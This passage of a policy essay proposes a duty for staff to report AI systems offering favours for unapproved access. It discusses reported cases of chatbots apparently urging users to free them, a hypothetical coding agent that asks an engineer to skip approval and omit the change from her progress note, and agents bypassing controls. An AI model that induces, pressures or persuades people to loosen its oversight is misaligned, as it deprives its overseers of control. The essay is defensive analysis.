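In other cases, people took risks for a chatbot. James, a technology worker in upstate New York who uses his middle name publicly, began discussing the nature of AI with ChatGPT in May 2025. Gold's *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion* reports that by June he was trying to "free the digital God from its prison." He spent $900 on a computer system to move the chatbot out of OpenAI's control. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) quotes him calling the plan a "top secret mission between me and the bot."

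James stopped after reading a newspaper article about Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, and telling his friends what had happened. In May 2025, Brooks had come to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break encryption. He contacted American and Canadian authorities to warn them, and his certainty weakened when nobody answered. Google's Gemini chatbot then told him the discovery was impossible. Brooks sued OpenAI that November, and both men now help run a support group.

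Secrecy kept James's project going until talking to other people ended it. This resembles Lonetree's espionage case, in which he also struggled to find someone to tell. Brooks's case is less encouraging for a reporting duty. He did contact the authorities, but he reported the chatbot's false claim and did not see the chatbot's influence on him as the thing to report.

*Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a lawsuit that Jonathan Gavalas's father filed against Google in March 2026. The lawsuit alleges that Gavalas, a Florida man, came to see Gemini as his wife and that the chatbot sent him on missions. In late September 2025, he went armed with knives to an area near Miami's airport to intercept a truck, which never appeared. He killed himself a few days later.

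Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* summarizes the suit's claims that Gemini adopted a romantic persona Gavalas had not requested, and that some of the missions were meant to "liberate" it. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* also reports the allegation that Gemini convinced him that he had been chosen to lead a war to free it, and that his father was a "foreign intelligence asset." If this is accurate, the conversations offered Gavalas companionship and status, and gave him a reason to distrust someone who might have stopped him.

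These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. Google said that it was reviewing them, and that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline.

Such cases probably involve a small share of users, but chatbots have many users. Michigan Public reports that OpenAI estimates 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of mania or psychosis. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused those signs, and most of these people presumably never try to act on its behalf.

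### Whether any case meets the definition

No documented case clearly shows an AI system offering a person a benefit, on its own initiative, to serve an unauthorized aim. The closest cases each lack part of the definition or depend on unproven claims.

| Case | Benefit to the person | System's own initiative | Unauthorized aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail tests, 2025 | None, only a threat | Yes, in a fictional setting | Yes |
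| Beer for a convention, 2026 | Payment | Apparently | No |
| MJ Rathbun, 2026 | None, only public pressure | Probably | Authorized goal, unauthorized method |
| James, 2025 | A sense of mission | Unclear | Yes, escape from OpenAI's control |
| Gavalas, 2025 | Affection and status, allegedly | Alleged | Alleged |

Gavalas's case comes closest to an inducement from an AI system. Even if every allegation is true, it would be hard to show that Gemini offered affection in exchange for carrying out the missions. A chatbot could produce the same messages by continuing a story with a lonely user, without pursuing its own freedom.

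### The case for doubt

Sceptics can build on this point. Martin and Mercer, who take AI insiders seriously, warn that apparent deceit may only result from statistical prediction applied to ambiguous instructions, and note that nearly all mainstream models tend to flatter their users. A user who suggests that a chatbot is trapped may therefore get a moving account of its captivity, whatever the system's goals are. On this view, it is more accurate to say that James helped create a story he came to believe than that he was recruited.

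People also tend to see more independence in AI agents than there is. JURIST notes that an agent that hires someone usually acts for a company or developer. The Shamblog cites an early Tsinghua University study estimating that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A strange offer to an employee from an AI agent is currently more likely to come from a criminal or foreign intelligence service using the agent than from a system with its own aims.

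That is a good argument against treating AI inducements as common, but a weaker one for ignoring them. An employee who accepts an AI system's offer and opens a restricted file does the same damage whether the system had a plan or was continuing a story. Insider-threat standards already cover harm that people do unwittingly.

The lack of cases means more if people have looked for them. Martin and Mercer say that nobody is actively searching for AI insiders, so it is unsurprising that few have been found. But offers from AI systems should be easier to find than offers from human recruiters, because the company that runs a chatbot often has a transcript, while an unreported conversation in a bar leaves no record. Sceptics could fairly say that if AI systems were making many such offers, someone should have found one by now.

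Companies may keep transcripts that no one reads. The Gavalas family's lawyer told O'Brien it was unclear whether Google's human reviewers had ever seen the most alarming conversations. A company could learn a good deal by checking a random sample. If it read 10,000 randomly chosen agent sessions and found no unauthorized offers, the true rate would probably be below 3 in 10,000. At a million sessions a day, that would still allow for as many as 300 offers daily, so the company would have to read many more sessions to rule out even a fairly large problem.

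## A duty to disclose inducements from AI systems

An engineer probably has no specific legal duty to tell anyone if her AI assistant offers her a favor in exchange for a permission it is not allowed to have. Lawmakers have begun to require reports of dangerous AI incidents, but the requirements apply to the companies that build the systems and mostly cover harm that has already happened.

### What developers must report

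California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

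Most of the incidents on the law's list involve actual harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An AI system that trades a favor for a permission may well be deceiving the company, but one permission would rarely show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

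The law also requires the catastrophe to come about in certain ways, including a model escaping control or committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. Those crimes include extortion but not bribery, so an AI system that threatens an engineer comes closer to the law's wording than one that pays her. An offer meant to help the system escape could still count.

Two other states have passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois's governor signed one in July 2026 that adds reporting requirements for risks from AI models, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its deadline is 72 hours, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

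In Europe, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out voluntary safety commitments for companies whose models could pose systemic risks. Its deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office include two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code also calls for protection against insider threats, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

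The United States has no general federal rule requiring AI companies to disclose dangerous incidents. A company that finds alarming behavior in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the behavior also causes something like a data breach or a loss to investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*).

Two House bills come closer to covering inducements from AI systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report a model that tries to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, even if it fails (Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*). The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would also count unauthorized access to a model's weights,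 the numbers that make up a trained model. The bill went to committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In the Senate, bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

| Rule | Status | Closest trigger to an AI inducement | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | A model deceives its developer, with much higher risk of catastrophe | 15 days |
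| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code | Voluntary | A serious incident | Two or five days in the cases above |
| Moran's bill | Proposed | A model tries to evade oversight | Seven days |

All four put the duty on companies. SB 53 protects some employees who speak up but does not penalize an employee who stays silent.

The closest existing rule to an individual duty to disclose AI inducements is probably the reporting duty for clearance holders. SEAD 3's conduct-based item covers attempts to obtain classified information by enticement or coercion, without specifying who makes them. A clearance holder whose AI assistant offered a favor in exchange for a classified file it was not authorized to see would arguably have to report the offer. But the item would not cover a request to widen the assistant's permissions or switch off its monitoring.

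### Whistleblower protection and company practice

SB 53 protects "covered employees," those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Many American employees who file a contact report get less follow-up than this, and often get none.

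LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several gaps in the law. The law does not make clear whether "covered employee" means a company's whole security staff or only part of its safety team. It generally leaves out contractors, though companies often use them to test models for dangerous behavior. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the anonymous channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to be protected against retaliation. Someone could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim if the company identified and punished them. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although an employee can also sue.

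An engineer who reports an odd offer could easily fall into these gaps. She may not be able to explain how one permission could contribute to 50 deaths, and she should not have to. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, prefer a proposed federal law that would protect reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public safety or national security. A version that senators have proposed adding to the annual defense bill would also cover contractors. New York, by contrast, removed the whistleblower section from its act before the act took effect.

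The FRONTIER Act could narrow the protections further. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes the whistleblower section as the best provision of an earlier draft and suggests that the bill drops it. The bill would also override state rules on incident reporting.

The EU code relies partly on company culture. It calls for companies to remind staff periodically of their whistleblower policy and to let staff challenge decisions internally, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

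Company practice is harder to see from outside. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay on reporting by AI systems, cites OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns as an example of existing whistleblowing policies. These policies cover matters such as theft and breaches of a safety framework. The essay also cites Anthropic's plans for much wider monitoring of its own automated research.

Whistleblowing policies fit an AI inducement poorly. An engineer who has refused an AI system's offer knows of no wrongdoing by a colleague or by the company, so her disclosure would be closer to a contact report. A company may cover such approaches in confidential security training, so its public policies are a poor guide to what staff are told. AI companies have reason to think about human recruiters. *The Executive Blind Spot in Corporate Counterintelligence* (Bosch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Nvidia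 was investigating whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted its chief executive.

Two published proposals come close to a duty to report AI inducements, but neither would place that duty on staff. The measures Pistillo and colleagues recommend apply to the AI models themselves. *AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes that companies train their AI systems to report misconduct by people or other AI systems. In its main example, an AI agent finds that its user has given an outside account access to unreleased models and reports this without telling the user.

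The two proposals disagree about such an agent. Pistillo and colleagues list whistleblowing by AI models among the behaviors that could amount to leaking secrets. The essay quotes a passage from a model's safety documentation in which Anthropic calls such whistleblowing unintended. An agent that noticed another system's offer might help, but a company would first have to decide whether it wants agents that keep secrets from their users.

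### Who should report, and what

The design below is original analysis, not a published proposal. It borrows from the personnel rules described earlier, and nobody has tested it.

The duty should cover people who can give an AI system something it cannot get on its own. At an AI company, these are mainly the engineers who grant permissions or handle model weights, the staff who test and monitor models, and the managers who can shut a model down. At a bank or a ministry, they are the administrators who control an agent's accounts, payments and logs. Coverage should depend more on access than on job title, so it should include contractors. It should not include a clerk who uses a chatbot to draft letters, though such a clerk should be able to report voluntarily.

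Covered staff would report any of these events:

- an AI system offers a benefit for changing its access or oversight without the usual approval
- an AI system makes a threat to get such a change
- an AI system asks someone to hide something from the people responsible for it

The rule needs the phrase "without the usual approval" because almost every request for permission implies a benefit. An agent that asks for access to a database, for example, can finish sooner with it. If staff had to report every such request, they would soon ignore the rule.

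| What the system does | Reportable? |
|---|---|
| Files a normal request for database access and notes that it would save time | No |
| Promises to finish an engineer's overdue work tonight if she skips the approval | Yes |
| Suggests leaving a failed test out of a summary for the safety team | Yes |
| Remarks that it would rather not be shut down | No |
| Begs an engineer to copy it to a private server, offering nothing | Only if it also asks for secrecy |

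Staff should report a message even if they suspect that it was a glitch or came from a person posing as an AI system, because the security officer is better placed to find out. People who test models for this behavior as part of their job would not have to report messages they receive during those tests, much as SB 53 excludes such tests.

### When and to whom

A company could reasonably require employees to report an offer by the next working day, or immediately if they have already agreed to it. The deadline needs to be short because an AI system can make the same offer to a hundred people in an afternoon, while an intelligence officer may take weeks to approach a second target. Prompt reporting also helps the company meet its own deadline under SB 53, which is 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident. It is unclear whether an engineer's private knowledge counts as the developer's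 discovery.

Employees should report to a named person who can suspend the system's permissions and does not work for the team that builds or sells it. They should do so by phone or in person. *AIs as Whistleblowers* notes that research agents can read a company's files and Slack messages, so an agent might see an emailed report about itself before that person does. Similarly, if the software that sorts reports runs on the model concerned or a closely related one, that model could in effect decide whether anyone reads the report.

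Staff also need a plain instruction not to ask the AI system whether its offer is reportable, and not to have it write the report. Many people now ask an assistant such questions out of habit.

People should be able to report an offer to an outside body if the company ignores their report. California's Office of Emergency Services must accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but it only has to review those from developers. It also seems unlikely to pursue a report of an offer that caused no harm. The state attorney general is a better choice for covered employees who see a serious danger, but everyone else has only a weak backup.

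### Protection and leniency

Even before laws improve, a company can promise not to punish anyone for receiving an offer or for making a mistaken report in good faith. The promise should cover contractors and should not depend on how much harm the offer could have caused.

People who accepted an offer need a separate promise. The company could promise an engineer who granted the permission that she will keep her job if she reports it before anyone confronts her and helps reverse the change. It could be less lenient the longer she waits after realizing what she has done. The company cannot promise that prosecutors will ignore a crime, such as the theft of model weights, and it should tell staff so plainly.

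A company that would probably find an unauthorized permission in its logs can offer less leniency for disclosing it than a company that rarely checks them.

It would be sensible to start without a penalty for failing to report. Many employees will not recognize the first offers as offers, and harsher sanctions can push a frightened person toward accepting one. A penalty might be fair later for someone who had attended the training, clearly understood an offer and did not report it.

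### Triage with conversation logs

Suppose a company has 2,000 covered staff who each have 50 exchanges with AI systems a day, which makes 25 million exchanges over 250 working days. If one exchange in a million contains an inducement from the AI system, there are about 25 inducements a year. If staff report 15 of them and also file 600 mistaken reports, only 2.4% of the reports are correct. Such low percentages are common when people are asked to report something rare.

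It matters much less here because the security officer can usually read the conversation. Checking all 615 reports takes about 100 hours a year at ten minutes each, compared with nearly 25,000 hours at the 40 hours each assumed earlier for contact reports.

Logs also let investigators search for other people who received the same offer. The 25 inducements might come from five faults, such as a flawed version of a model or a badly written instruction, with each fault producing five offers. If each recipient has a 60% chance of reporting and decides independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the five people affected by a given fault will report. Searching the logs for similar offers could then find the other four. In practice the chance of a report would be lower, since an offer that seems harmless to one engineer may seem harmless to all of them. The search could also miss offers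 that were worded differently.

Spy-catchers can't look up everyone else a recruiter has invited to dinner.

Logs may not cover a personal account, a model running on someone's own computer or a spoken conversation. An agent with enough access might also delete or change its own records, so the company should store copies where the agent cannot reach them.

A company could also measure how often its staff report inducements from AI systems by staging harmless offers and counting the reports. Nobody has managed to measure this for recruitment approaches. If staff reported 10 of 40 staged offers, the estimated reporting rate would be 25%, though with so few tests the true rate could be between about 13% and 41%. The tests would also make staff wonder whether any tempting offer was real, as the FBI's letter from "Vladimir" may have done for clearance holders. They should be rare and open to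 discussion afterward, or staff will come to expect tricks from the security office.

Governments face the triage problem on a larger scale. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, includes how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California's law works. It also says the state needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. An internal duty would help, because a developer cannot report what its staff have not told it.

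### An engineer with overdue work

An engineer at an AI company is moving a training system to new servers with help from a coding agent. The work is four days late. The agent tells her it can finish overnight if she gives it access to the server where the company stores unreleased models. A second engineer normally has to approve such access, which takes two days. The agent points out that she can technically grant it alone, and suggests leaving the change out of her progress note.

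She may not see this as a bribe, because the agent is offering only to do its job. But the benefit to her is real, and it depends on her skipping an approval. The suggestion about the progress note is a second reason to report. If she knows the rule, she can recognize both reasons without forming an opinion about the agent's goals.

Suppose she refuses and calls the security officer on Tuesday morning. The officer finds the conversation, suspends the agent's credentials and preserves the logs. A search shows that the agent made similar suggestions to three other engineers, one of whom agreed. The officer also revokes the permission that engineer gave and checks whether the agent has copied anything.

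The officer can then wait before confronting the engineer who agreed. The company could tell the whole team by noon that an agent has been proposing unapproved access, and give everyone until the next day to come forward. The company already has the evidence and the access is gone, so this warning doesn't carry the risk it would in an espionage case, where it would let a spy destroy evidence or flee. The engineer gets a fair chance at leniency, and the officer learns whether the engineer understood what he was doing.

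Suppose instead that the first engineer grants the permission on Monday, the agent finishes the work, and on Wednesday she begins to worry. Without a leniency rule, she would probably remove the permission quietly. That would end the agent's access but hide what it did during those two days, and her three colleagues would still be dealing with the same agent. With the rule, she would report two days late and probably receive a warning, and the search would begin on Wednesday.

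The company may not have to report anything to the government. Under SB 53, two days of extra access would probably not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Even if the agent had copied a model's weights, the law's provision on stolen weights would apply to developers only if someone died or was injured. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so it would cover the copying. Moran's bill might cover the original request as an attempt to evade oversight.

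The investigation could well find that the agent had no hidden aim and had only learned that approvals slow work down. The engineer's report would still have been useful because it showed that one person could bypass the second approval.

### Where the comparison with espionage holds

A reporting duty is most useful when the recruiter needs both a person's help and their silence. An AI system needs both when it depends on someone for a signature, a password or a physical delivery. Once the person reports the offer, the company can remove the access and look for others who received one.

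A report about an AI system may achieve more than one about a foreign intelligence officer, because copies of a model share its flaws. One reported conversation can lead the developer to correct a problem for all the model's users. A report about an officer affects only that officer, and colleagues with other methods carry on.

The duty does not help against an AI system that can act alone. In July 2026, according to Merken and Scarcella, OpenAI said that rogue AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI company. The agents seem to have done this without an accomplice, so there was no offer for anyone to report. As AI systems become more capable, they may need people less, and the duty would cover a smaller part of the danger. But tighter technical controls would make human help more valuable to AI systems,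 so a company that improves its containment should take inducements more seriously.

It is also unclear whether reports would deter an AI system. A foreign service weighs the risk of losing an officer against the value of a recruit. An AI system might respond to the risk of losing access, or it might make offers without weighing the consequences. It is therefore safer to justify the duty only by its value in detecting these offers.

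### Where the comparison weakens

The rules for foreign contacts depend partly on who the other party is. That approach fails with AI systems, because the people who would have to report talk to them all day. In the example of 2,000 staff, a rule that covered every exchange would produce 100,000 reports a day, about three times as many as DCSA receives in a year. Even a rule limited to "continuing" relationships would cover nearly everyone who regularly uses the same assistant.

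An identity-based rule might still suit a few cases, such as an employee who spends hours a day with a companion chatbot and discusses work with it. But a rule about attachment would be intrusive and hard to apply, and a rule about secrecy or offers would reveal most of the same cases.

A more serious weakness is that an AI system may persuade an engineer without offering her anything. It could argue over several weeks that a safety test is cruel or that a manager is reckless, until she acts on what she now regards as her own judgment. No single message would trigger the duty. The company could extend the duty to any request to do something unauthorized, which would cover the agent that begs for a private copy. That would also cover many requests from agents that have misunderstood their permissions, so it seems better to make these reports voluntary at first. Slow persuasion would probably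 still go unreported. Requiring a second person to approve important changes is a better defense, since the system then has to persuade two people.

Some people will volunteer to help an AI system, just as most known American spies volunteered. James, the technology worker who tried to move a chatbot out of OpenAI's control, believed in the mission and probably would not have reported it. A company may notice such a person from its logs, but only if the conversations take place on its systems.

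The employer's interests may be the most important difference. A government that receives a contact report wants to catch the recruiter, whereas an AI company that receives a report about its own model learns something that could delay a product or alarm investors. The company may also acquire a legal duty to report the incident, with a deadline that starts when the company discovers it. A manager who wants to avoid discovering incidents can easily do so by making it unpleasant for employees to report them.

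AI companies have discouraged staff from speaking out in the past. Sayidali and colleagues describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The dispute was about public criticism, not internal reports, but an employee deciding whether to report an awkward fact would probably remember it.

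Outsiders can reduce this problem without reading every report. Directors could see all reports each quarter, as SB 53 already requires for its anonymous channel. An auditor could compare a sample of logs with the reports the company recorded. Regulators could also ask for yearly totals of the offers staff reported and those the company found itself, and could question a company that has thousands of agents but no reports. New York's new AI office might be able to ask for these totals without another law because, according to Cooley, it can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements."

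### Surveillance of staff

Checking reports against logs requires someone to read employees' conversations with AI systems. Even at work, people tell these systems about their health, their marriages and their managers. If employees think the security office is reading their conversations, they may move to private accounts, where the company has no logs.

*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that reporting by AI systems would add little to the loss of privacy, because AI companies already plan extensive internal monitoring. This is true of collecting the data but less true of using it, since a log kept to diagnose errors does an employee little harm until someone reads it for signs of disloyalty.

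The searches can be narrower than those of an ordinary insider-threat program. The offer comes from the AI system, so investigators can search only what the system wrote. They would read the employee's messages only when the system's words contain an apparent offer, threat or request for secrecy. The company should keep the results out of performance reviews and record who looked at each conversation. Searches limited this way would miss an employee who proposes the deal herself, but the duty to report would not have caught her either.

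A stronger objection is that people could make false reports. The essay warns that they might misuse such channels to damage colleagues. A duty to report one's own conversations is fairly safe from this, because the log records what happened. Reports about a colleague's conversations are riskier, so the duty should exclude them.

### People who care about AI welfare

Some employees believe that AI systems may have experiences that matter morally. A careless company could treat this belief as a warning sign, much as investigators have sometimes treated having family in China. That would be unfair, since a person can hold this belief and still follow every security rule. It would also be self-defeating, because these employees are probably more likely than others to listen to an AI system's appeals and may be the first to notice a pattern. They will keep it to themselves if reporting it marks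 them as sympathizers.

The conduct-based triggers help because they don't depend on what an employee believes. An engineer does nothing reportable by arguing in a meeting that the company should stop deleting old models, or by listening to a model describe its fear of deletion. The duty begins only if the model offers something in exchange for an unapproved change, threatens someone or asks for secrecy.

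But a sincere believer may see reporting as a betrayal, particularly if the company is likely to respond by deleting or retraining the system. The company could partly ease this worry by promising to preserve a copy of the model and the conversation, and by letting someone who knows about AI welfare review the case. Preserving a copy costs little compared with training a model, and investigators need the original to study what went wrong.

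Employees also need an approved way to report a system's apparent distress when no offer is involved. If the security office is the only channel, it will file reports made out of compassion together with cases of disloyalty. A separate channel gives a troubled engineer an alternative to secretly helping the system, as long as people who use it sometimes see a result.

None of this will persuade someone who is convinced that freeing the system is a moral obligation, because that person has already weighed the duty to report and rejected it. The company has to rely instead on the second approver and on storing the models where no one person can release them.
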